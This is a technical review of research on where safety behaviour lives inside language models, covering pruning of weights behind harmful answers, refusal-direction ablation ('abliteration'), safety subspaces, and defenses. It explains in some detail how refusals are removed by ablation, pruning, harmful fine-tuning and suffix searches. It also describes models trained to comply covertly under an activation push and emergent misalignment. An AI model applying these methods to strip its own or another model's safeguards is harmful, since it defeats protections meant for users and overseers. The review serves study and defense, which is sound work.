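A weight matrix that maps one list of 4,096 numbers to another has about 16.8 million weights. Training could change all of them by $\Delta W = u v^\top$, which would alter the output only along the direction $u$. It could instead change only the 4,096 diagonal weights, 0.02 percent of the total, and alter the output in every direction.

Preference training in practice looks more like the second case. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each training stage. DPO left 81.4 percent of the weights in Tülu 3 8B unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged in the models examined. Yet DPO's changes to the Tülu matrices had, on average, 99.8 percent of the highest possible rank. Unlike effective rank, this measure counts every dimension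 equally, however small the change along it, so the result is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that a few directions accounted for most of what safety fine-tuning did to activations.

Finding which weights a behaviour depends on requires pruning, which means setting weights to zero and checking what the model can no longer do. We can't identify them just by knowing which weights training changed.

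### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer once something has bypassed its refusal. They gave each weight a signed importance score, averaged over many harmful requests and answers $x$:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right], \qquad L(x) = -\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{request})$$

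Setting a weight to zero changes the loss $L$ by roughly $-I$. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, its score $I$ is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10 percent less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, removing the weight would make the answer more likely. Without the sign, these two weights would seem equally important, although one supports harmful answers and the other suppresses them.

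The researchers collected answers to 412 AdvBench requests from a version of each model that no longer refused, and computed the scores on those answers. They also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and kept any weight that ranked high. They then pruned the remaining weights that most supported harmful answers, about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

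The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from a different collection between 0 and 1 for willingness and specificity. Pruning reduced these scores under nearly every attack. It reduced them by more than 99 percent in all three models when the researchers translated requests into other languages and added a role-playing instruction. Pruning was less effective against prompts containing many invented harmful exchanges. With 256 exchanges, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.02 in the smaller Qwen model but only from 0.43 to 0.24 in Llama. With 16 exchanges, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original.

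In the hardest test, the researchers disabled refusal by pruning other weights and also wrote the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. That is a large effect for so few weights, but two of the three models could still produce a good deal of harmful content. On prompts from AdvBench, which also supplied the pruning data, the best settings cut Llama's score by up to 97 percent. The effect evidently depends partly on how closely the test resembles the pruning data.

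A pruned model usually goes back to refusing, even when its answer already begins by complying. If it can't refuse, it often produces repetitive or incoherent text. Pruning harmed general abilities less. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 68 to 64 percent, and instruction following declined most. But those benchmarks don't measure some of the damage to neighbouring topics. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2 to 70 percent. The smaller Qwen model answered most of these questions but apologised first 73 percent of the time.

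### Whether the weights are specific to harm

Deleting weights may damage abilities at random, so Orgad and colleagues ran several controls. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers less than pruning the top ones, especially under the strongest attack.

The researchers also applied the method to factual knowledge, using answers to TriviaQA questions in place of harmful answers. As the models lost factual knowledge, their ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't isolate every ability it is applied to. But the comparison is awkward because harmful answers need facts to be useful, whereas trivia answers don't need harmful content to be correct. Another narrow kind of writing, such as recipes or legal letters, would be a fairer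 control. The paper doesn't claim that harmful generation is the only separable ability.

The same weights seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. The researchers chose weights using requests from one category of harm, excluding requests that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Pruning weights chosen from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and almost all other pairs of categories gave similar results. Weights chosen from different categories also overlapped considerably, but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia.

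This doesn't establish that the models have a general concept of harm. All the requests used for pruning came from AdvBench, and answers to its blunt commands are similar in form. Because the pruning spared weights needed for ordinary instructions, it should have spared those for writing a helpful list of steps, but it may still have removed weights that switch the model from refusing to complying. The rise in refusals after pruning suggests that it removed some of these.

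The weights that support harmful answers are few but scattered across layers, whereas refusal behaves like a gate at one stage of the computation. For refusal, pruning only the relevant weights within five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful answers, pruning within either half of the layers was not enough in any model. Pruning within a different block of half the layers worked in Llama, but no such block worked in either Qwen model.

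### Producing harm and recognising it

Zhao and colleagues moved activations to separate recognising harm from refusing it. Orgad and colleagues studied a third ability, producing harmful content. They pruned the weights responsible for it and tested what else the models could still do with harmful requests.

| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
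| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Calls harmful requests harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Calls harmless requests harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

The pruned models lost almost all of their ability to produce harmful answers but mostly kept their other abilities. Recognition got worse in Llama, which now classified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful. The researchers had to supply the opening words of the answers for every measure except refusal, because the pruned models refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful.

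Refusal and recognition of harm were harder to separate. The researchers removed refusal in two ways, one of which pruned about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. The heavier pruning cut the share of harmful requests that the smaller Qwen model called harmful from 99 to 18 percent, and the lighter pruning cut it to 63 percent. After the heavier pruning, the model also gave bad explanations, such as objecting to a request about pirating software because the phrase might refer to games about pirates. Llorente-Saguer's refusal-ablated models, by contrast, still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally. A model may keep this distinction in its activations but lose the ability to report it.

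### Base and aligned models compared

The evidence that alignment causes this concentration comes from pruning models at different stages of training. Orgad and colleagues pruned each model to many different degrees and plotted harmfulness against TriviaQA accuracy. A single degree of pruning would be misleading, because removing enough weights stops any model from writing anything, including harmful answers. If harmful generation is separable, harmfulness falls steeply before accuracy does, whereas the two fall together if it shares its weights with the model's other abilities.

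The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. For the first column of results, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. For the second, which covers only tuned models, they also removed refusal.

| Model | Opening supplied | Opening supplied and refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 94.9% | 97.0% |
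| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 97.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Instruct | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, base | 95.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Instruct | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, after midtraining | 54.7% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, after long documents | 77.6% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, after SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
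| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

In the first results column, harmful generation appears more separable after tuning in Llama, Mistral and Olmo, but most of the apparent separability in Mistral and the Olmo SFT model disappeared once the researchers removed refusal. The judge gives refusals very low scores, so pruning can succeed in this test just by making a model refuse more. Pruning succeeded largely this way in Mistral, where refusals under this attack rose from 40 to 82 percent, and in the Olmo SFT model, where they rose from 46 to 96 percent. According to the paper, Mistral's developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training.

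From DPO onwards, Olmo kept its separability without refusal. Reinforcement learning, whose data had no safety category, left the figure about the same. With a stricter limit of 5 points of accuracy, the reductions were 38.5 percent after SFT, 83.1 percent after DPO and 72.8 percent after reinforcement learning. The researchers propose that alignment works in two stages. SFT adds a refusal gate, and later training gathers critical parts of harmful generation into a few weights, which they call mechanistic compression.

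This is the best evidence covered here that alignment concentrates anything related to harm, apart from refusal. Labunets found a similar change at the same training stage in a smaller Olmo model, where ablating the refusal direction became much more effective after DPO. Neither result shows that DPO caused the change, and only about a tenth of Olmo 3's DPO prompts concerned safety. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the cause would require a controlled training experiment.

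The test without refusal also included no base model, so the claim that concentration goes deeper than refusal rests on comparing tuned models with one another, mainly Olmo after SFT and after DPO. The base models' harmful answers also came from a different procedure, in which each base model continued the first ten tokens generated by its instruction-tuned counterpart.

The Qwen base models are hard to fit into this account because they were already as separable as the tuned ones. The researchers note that these models already refused some harmful requests, which suggests that their pretraining included alignment data. Yet Olmo after midtraining was far less separable, even though it refused 45 percent of the time under the same attack, compared with 40 percent for the larger Qwen base model. These rates come from a keyword detector that also counts warnings as refusals, so they may be a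 poor measure of how much safety data each model had seen.

Across models and accuracy limits, the reduction in harmfulness after pruning correlated with the rise in refusals (0.656). The researchers take this as evidence that separability is related to what models have learned about refusing. But some correlation is unavoidable because every additional refusal lowers the harmfulness score, so the tests without refusal are more informative.

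Model size seems to matter too. Among Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, the researchers could not separate harmful generation from general ability at 1.5 billion weights, and could do so only with significant drawbacks at 7 billion. The 14- and 32-billion-weight models were the most separable. The researchers left refusal intact in this comparison, so it has the same weakness as the first column of the table. In the hardest test on new prompts, the 32-billion-weight model retained much more harmful ability than the 14-billion-weight one.

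### What pruning leaves behind

Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful generation but not sufficient. Keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest breaks the model, since writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, factual knowledge and other general abilities. The claim of necessity applies only to the model without further training. Fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmful answers, although more of them had the form of a harmful answer without useful content. Pruning had therefore disrupted the model's use of the knowledge behind those answers without erasing it.

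The researchers also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly. The domains were bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each domain, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, scored the weights on its answers to 1,000 other prompts, and pruned the high-scoring weights from the original model. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. It learned the narrow behaviour as well as an unpruned model did, but misbehaved less on unrelated questions. In most cases, pruning weights chosen from one domain also reduced the effect of fine-tuning on another.

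An earlier version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* attributed emergent misalignment to the compression of harmful abilities. A control in the later version weakens that explanation. Pruning the weights identified for answering harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than pruning the weights identified for emergent misalignment itself. Each behaviour seems to depend on a small set of weights shared across domains, but the two sets appear to be largely different, so harmfulness in general has not been shown to depend on a single set of weights.

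### Earlier work on refusal weights

The pruning method developed from a study of the opposite behaviour, refusal. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that two Llama 2 chat models needed to refuse harmful requests. They used the absolute value of the importance score and left in place the weights that general tasks also needed. Removing the other refusal weights, less than 3 percent of the total, raised the share of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse from zero to over 90 percent. In the 7-billion-weight model, average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent.

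The researchers repeated the analysis with ranks, the components of a weight matrix that each write along one output direction. Fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5 percent, were critical for safety in the same sense. The analysis had to set aside what general tasks needed. Without this step, removing just the most important rank for refusals reduced accuracy to 38 percent.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether probes could find the parts critical to safety. Probes on more than half of the model's attention heads (the separate units of each attention layer) distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes isolated safety less well than using the importance scores did. As with directions, information about harm was present in many places that the refusals didn't particularly depend on.

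They suggested that this sparsity might explain why safety training is so fragile, but their last experiment complicates that explanation. They froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest of the model on 100 ordinary instructions. Even with almost half of all weights frozen, the model failed to refuse 94 percent of harmful requests, the same share as with none frozen. If fine-tuning can undo refusals without changing the critical weights, their small number can't fully explain the fragility.

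The 3 percent and 0.001 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of weights that support refusing and the second is the share that support complying with harmful requests. The size of each set also depends on the method. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal with a lighter method that needed only about one weight for every 2,600 that the older method pruned.

### The search for a safety subspace

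Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its base model defines a safety subspace, a set of directions that a developer could protect. The researchers tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the main directions of the change from base to aligned model.

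The weight changes from harmful fine-tuning were no more concentrated in those directions than the changes from fine-tuning on mathematics. Changes along those directions had larger effects than changes along random directions, but they increased both harmfulness and mathematical ability. When the fine-tuning data contained both harmful and mathematical examples, removing the supposed safety directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect learning in general. They found similar results when they repeated the weight experiments on a small Llama model whose safety training consisted only of DPO.

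The two effects were not equally strong in every model. In Llama 2 7B, keeping the top quarter of the alignment directions preserved 36 percent of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10 percent for random directions. It preserved about 40 percent of the gain in mathematics, compared with about 30 percent for random directions. The mathematics figures are imprecise because they are rounded, but the alignment directions may have been specially connected to harm in that model.

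Another test measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with mathematics fine-tuning than with the developer's alignment change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two fine-tuning runs were short and shared a starting model and settings, while the developer's alignment was a much longer process. But that doesn't explain why, when the researchers did the safety training themselves, the safety change overlapped most with mathematics fine-tuning rather than harmful fine-tuning.

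They also compared the subspaces spanned by activations, and found that those for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for mathematics problems. They take this as evidence against linear separability, but overlapping subspaces don't rule it out. For example, harmful prompts might have activations at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and harmless ones at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each set spans the whole plane, so the subspaces overlap completely, but the line where the first coordinate equals 2 separates the two sets.

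### Why the findings can both be true

The experiments disagree mostly because they removed different things. Ponkshe and colleagues removed the largest directions of the whole alignment change without trying to spare those that general tasks also need. Wei and colleagues found the same entanglement when they didn't spare those directions, and found separable ranks only when they did. The components that matter most for safety can therefore be shared with general ability, even though a smaller remainder is not.

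A small set of weights can also span many directions. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 large weight matrices in its layers, so 80,000 pruned weights would average about 360 per matrix. If those 360 lie in different rows and columns, they span 360 directions. An experiment that keeps or removes only the few largest directions of a weight change could easily miss these weights.

The models differ as well. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion weights. Two of their models were Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion, the sizes at which Orgad and colleagues found either no separation or separation with serious side effects. Showing that the studies disagree about larger models would require running both tests on the same larger model.

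Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they reject the existence of a stable subspace that holds only safety and that a developer could protect during further training. The pruning results don't show that such a subspace exists, and the failure of freezing in Llama 2 is evidence against it. The pruning results support the narrower claim that some aligned models depend on a few scattered weights to write harmful answers. If preference training causes that dependence, it has made the harmful ability easier to remove, whereas the hypothesis predicts that safety becomes easier to remove.

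## Whether separability makes safety easier to remove

The hypothesis predicts that separability makes safety easier to remove. When harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart in activation space, anyone who can read the activations can easily find the direction between them. Ablating that direction does little other damage if it overlaps little with the model's other features, and it makes the model answer harmful requests if nothing else supports refusal. But separability directly affects only how easy the direction is to find, and it doesn't guarantee low overlap or the absence of other support for refusal.

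### From separable to removable

A wide gap between the classes does make the difference in means more accurate. Suppose that the class averages are $\Delta$ apart and that each of the $d$ entries of an activation varies within a class with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ prompts per class, the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}$$

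With 4,096 entries, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 100 prompts per class, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.98 when the averages are 4 apart and 0.74 when they are 1 apart. Using 1,600 prompts per class would also give 0.98 for the narrower gap, and prompts are easy to get. The direction is already easy to estimate in ordinary aligned models, so widening the gap further would hardly help anyone find it. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimated refusal directions in Llama-3.2-1B from separate sets of 300 prompts per class, and the directions had cosines of about 0.99 with one another.

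The damage from ablation depends on entanglement, the overlap between the directions of different features. Let $v$ be another feature's unit direction, and let $c$ be its cosine with the ablated direction $\hat r$. Ablation turns $v$ into $v - c\,\hat r$, whose squared length is $1 - c^2$, so the feature loses 64 percent of its squared length at a cosine of 0.8 and 16 percent at 0.4. For example, in two dimensions, ablating (1, 0) turns (0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6), and a later layer that reads the feature along its old direction gets only 36 percent of the original signal. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so ablating one would typically remove only about 0.02 percent of another's squared length.

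These losses depend on the angle between the directions, not on the distance between the classes. If training doubles the gap between the classes along the same direction, ablation does the same damage to other features. A model can therefore separate the classes widely along a direction that overlaps heavily with those of other features. Llama-3.1-8B may be such a case, since ablating its refusal direction also impaired its moral judgement.

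Backups also affect how easily safety can be removed. They may explain why ablating a model's own direction left most refusals intact in Du and colleagues' SFT model but almost none in the Instruct model.

### When a better separator is a worse target

Brugere and colleagues tested directly whether separability makes safety easier to remove. They trained a small set of extra weights to lower the Fisher ratio along the difference in means, which they recomputed at every step. They also trained the model to reproduce its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. They then ablated either the difference in means or the best linear separator, which also accounts for how activations vary within each class. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

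| Model | Direction ablated | AUROC along the direction | Harm after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Original | Best linear separator | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| Defended | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Defended | Best linear separator | 0.999 | 0.036 |

In three of the four rows the direction separates the classes almost perfectly, but harm after ablation ranges from 0.036 to 0.540. In the original model, removing the slightly better separator was less effective. Brugere and colleagues found that the best separator already distinguished the classes at the first layer, before the model could do much processing, so it probably tracks the content or wording of the prompt. How well a direction separates the classes is therefore a poor guide to whether removing it will stop refusals.

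The experiment does support a narrower version of the argument, because reducing separation along this particular direction made refusal harder to remove. Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the penalty on separability. After ablation, harm was 0.801 in the original model, 0.381 in the model trained without the penalty, and 0.052 in the model trained with it. The rest of the training therefore accounted for about half of the improvement.

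It's less clear why the defense works. The defended model may no longer depend on a narrow refusal signal, or it may still depend on one that the difference in means no longer finds. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attack that searches the defended model for directions by their effect on refusals, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in undefended models. One weaker test suggests some of the protection comes from hiding the signal. When attacks could choose any of the last five prompt tokens instead of only the final one, the worst-case harm in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.328. Extending the training to all five tokens lowered it to 0.133.

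### Making toxicity easier to remove

The closest controlled test of whether a clearer representation is easier to remove involves toxic language, not refusal. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of a small model, OLMo-1B, on the same amount of filtered web text. They added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan so that toxic text made up 0 to 25 percent of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

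They reasoned that a model that rarely sees toxic text might represent toxicity along directions it mostly uses for other features, so suppressing toxicity would damage those other features too. They first tested this idea in a toy transformer whose residual stream had only 4 dimensions for 12 features. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature. As they added training data for rare features, the entanglement of those features fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

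The toy model exaggerates the problem. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the most entangled pair must have an absolute cosine of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For the toy model, this is 0.43. For a million features in the 1,024 dimensions of OLMo-1B, it is 0.03. A real model may entangle toxicity with other features, but a shortage of dimensions forces much less entanglement than in the toy model.

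Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy in OLMo-1B instead of entanglement. They trained a probe on each attention head to recognise toxic text, and average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model with 25 percent toxic data than in the one with none. The model with toxic data also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters more for steering. The researchers then steered 30 heads in each model away from toxicity. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on 10 percent toxic data. It shows toxicity on two sets of prompts, scored from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where higher means worse predictions.

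| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

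Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With even weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at the same setting. The fairest comparison is between settings that damage the models' language about equally. Medium steering of the model trained on toxic text gave a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 2.88. At those settings, toxicity on ToxiGen was 8.2 for the model trained on toxic text and 19.8 for the clean model, but on RealToxicityPrompts the model trained on toxic text had no advantage.

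Two results fit poorly with the entanglement explanation. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model trained with toxic data and by only 0.28 in the clean one, whereas suppressing a less entangled feature should raise the loss less. (The same nominal strength may have moved activations further in the model trained with toxic data.) Also, the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as Li and colleagues added toxic text, but beyond 10 percent toxic text this no longer made toxicity easier to remove. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10 percent and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's.

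The benefit also appeared after DPO, when toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10 percent toxic data. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6 respectively. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts, which succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent of the time against the model with toxic data. With so few prompts, chance could explain that gap.

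In this study, the clearer representation helped the defender because the suppressed feature was unwanted. Orgad and colleagues' pruning of harmful generation helped the defender for the same reason. If a clear representation of refusal is just as easy to suppress, it helps the adversary.

### Safety data in pretraining

Pretraining data can also affect how well refusals survive ablation. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of data. They scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. One mixture was unfiltered, and another kept only text that scored 0. Others added unsafe text rewritten as educational material, dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, or articles explaining why such requests are wrong. They also tried inserting a warning tag at about 5 percent of positions in unsafe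 text. They then instruction-tuned all the models on data that included safety data.

After instruction tuning, harmful requests almost never succeeded against any of the models. After Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, these requests succeeded 38.8 percent of the time against the model trained on unfiltered data and 43.8 percent against the one trained on only the safest text. Adding rewritten unsafe text to the safest text lowered the rate to 33.6 percent. Then adding refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, moral explanations to 20.0 percent, and warning tags to about 8 percent. Adding the tags only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30 percent.

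*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested refusal ablation on six of these models, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Three models lost many of their refusals: those pretrained on unfiltered text, on only the safest text, and on the safest text plus rewritten unsafe text. The last of these had refused the largest number of harmful prompts before ablation. Adding either refusal dialogues or warning tags to the rewritten text preserved more refusals, and the model with both kept nearly all of them. So the data that helped refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning also tended to help them survive ablation.

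Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile and that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the safety signal through the model. But they did not test a model pretrained with refusal dialogues alone, and the model that combined refusals with rewritten text held up fairly well. They also did not count the directions involved, so the spreading is a conjecture. Maini and colleagues designed the warning tags to push safe and unsafe text further apart inside the model. If the tags did so, greater separation accompanied refusals that were harder to remove.

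The ablation method is also a problem. According to the paper, Agnihotri and colleagues subtracted each class's average from its activations, then took the main axis of the remaining variation. This subtraction removes the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so the axis need not be a refusal direction. Ablating it evidently affected refusals in some models, but Qwen3 lost none. A model that kept its refusals may have resisted ablation of its refusal direction, or the method may have missed that direction.

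### What an adversary can change

Some evidence counts against the argument that separability makes safety easier to remove. Models that separate harmful from harmless prompts more widely also tend to resist adversarial prompts better. For example, among the models that Haldar, Mei and colleagues trained, the only one whose separation shrank also failed against nearly all adversarial prompts.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, tried to concentrate information about harm in a linear subspace. They rewrote the training answers so that the model first reasons about a request, names any unsafe concepts in it, and only then refuses or answers. The table gives the average success rate across six kinds of jailbreak after training on ordinary or rewritten answers. LoFiT and ReFT are fine-tuning methods that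 learn small changes to activations.

| Model and method | Ordinary answers | Answers that name the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoFiT | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReFT | 39.5% | 20.6% |

In Qwen, the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 32.8 to 21.2 percent, and mathematics and coding scores hardly changed, so the gains did not come from refusing everything. After the new training, harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, were clearly separate from helpful ones in plots of Llama's middle layers.

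However, those plots are the only evidence that the training concentrated anything, and the model had more time to reason before answering. Another method, which trained on safety reasoning without the named concepts, reduced the average for Llama with LoFiT to 17.1 percent, so most of the improvement may come from reasoning. Naming the specific concepts still seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues simplified the reasoning, for instance by using the same generic concept for every unsafe prompt, the jailbreak success rate rose by 3.5 to 36 percentage points, depending on the attack.

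Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about concepts that are not linearly represented. They claim that any edit that removes all information about harm, unless it makes every activation identical, distorts the activations more than replacing each with their overall average. This is false as stated. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for equally many harmless ones, while the second varies independently around zero with variance 9. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes all information about harm with an average squared distortion of 1, whereas replacing every activation with the average gives a distortion of 10. It is still true that a linear edit can leave behind information that a classifier with a curved boundary would detect.

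The apparent conflict with the removal argument largely disappears once we consider what the adversary can change. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's score on some direction is above the midpoint between the harmless and harmful averages, and the most effective hostile wording lowers the score by 3. If the averages are 4 apart, the wording only has to lower an average harmful prompt's score by 2, so the attack succeeds. If they are 8 apart, it has to lower the score by 4, so the attack fails. Ablation sets the score to zero however far apart the averages are. A wider gap therefore protects against people who can only write prompts, such as most users of a model hosted on a company's servers, but not when anyone can download and edit the weights.

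The ideal model for a defender would separate the classes widely, but along many directions that each support refusal. The defended models of Brugere and colleagues partly fit this description. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between the classes shrank from 5.4 to 0.1 standard deviations along the difference in means, and from 18.6 to 4.7 along the best separator. So most of the total separation disappeared too, but enough remained to tell the classes apart almost perfectly.

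### Safe behaviour with fragile internals

Adversaries can also push activations by a limited amount instead of removing a direction entirely. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that ordinary tests can miss a weakness to such pushes. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what those tests can certify and what an intervention can bring about. To demonstrate it, they started with three aligned models of 2 to 3 billion weights each, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained a version of each to refuse harmful requests as usual but to comply when they added a small, fixed vector to its activations at one middle layer.

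On direct harmful requests, the altered models were at least as safe as the originals. A probe trained on each original model distinguished refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both versions (AUROC about 1.0). But when Jiang and colleagues searched for the most effective small push on each prompt, the altered models complied with 54 to 86 percent of harmful requests, compared with 3 to 48 percent for the originals. Random pushes of the same size produced compliance at most 12 percent of the time. Further training on harmful examples raised the altered models' compliance to 80 percent within 5 steps, while the originals took 10 to 25 steps.

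These pairs of models had nearly identical probe scores but very different resistance to tampering, so good separability on a probe doesn't show how fragile refusal is. The comparison is limited, because an AUROC near 1.0 can hide large differences in distance, and because the probe read activations from the response and missed a change at the end of the prompt. The training was designed to move activations there towards those of an openly harmful model, and Jiang and colleagues found this shift when they measured that position.

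People without access to the internals could also exploit the weakness. Jiang and colleagues ran an automated search for hostile suffixes against the Llama models, and it succeeded on 52 percent of 25 requests for the altered model, compared with 16 percent for the original. The distinction between attacking the prompt and attacking the internals is therefore useful but not absolute, since some prompts can shift the model's internal state in the same way.

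The altered models prove that the audit gap can exist, but they are not evidence that safety training normally creates it. Jiang and colleagues ran the same tests on four released aligned models and found no large gap. The largest was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests under a push in the harmful direction and 8 of 60 under a random push.

### Training refusal to survive ablation

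If concentration makes refusal easier to remove, spreading it out should make it harder to remove. Labunets tried varied refusal openings, which made ablating a single direction less effective, but he did not test removing several directions at once. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that uses longer refusals to spread the signal over more of the answer. Models trained this way still refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests after ablation, a drop of at most 9.1 percent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports drops of 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models.

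Training on longer refusals lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by only 0.5 to 1.3 percent before ablation. After ablation, these models lost more of their general ability than ordinary models did, and none remained fully coherent. This suggests that the training entangled refusal with the rest of the model. That helps defenders, because anyone who ablates the direction also gets a worse model.

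Another approach is to train the model to refuse without its usual internal signal. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) ablates the refusal direction at random during training and rewards the model for refusing anyway, regularly recomputing the direction as the model changes. Young reports that the success rate of attacks on this direction in Llama-3-8B fell from 53 to 10 percent. Latent adversarial training, a more general method, searches for harmful perturbations of the activations and trains the model to behave safely despite them.

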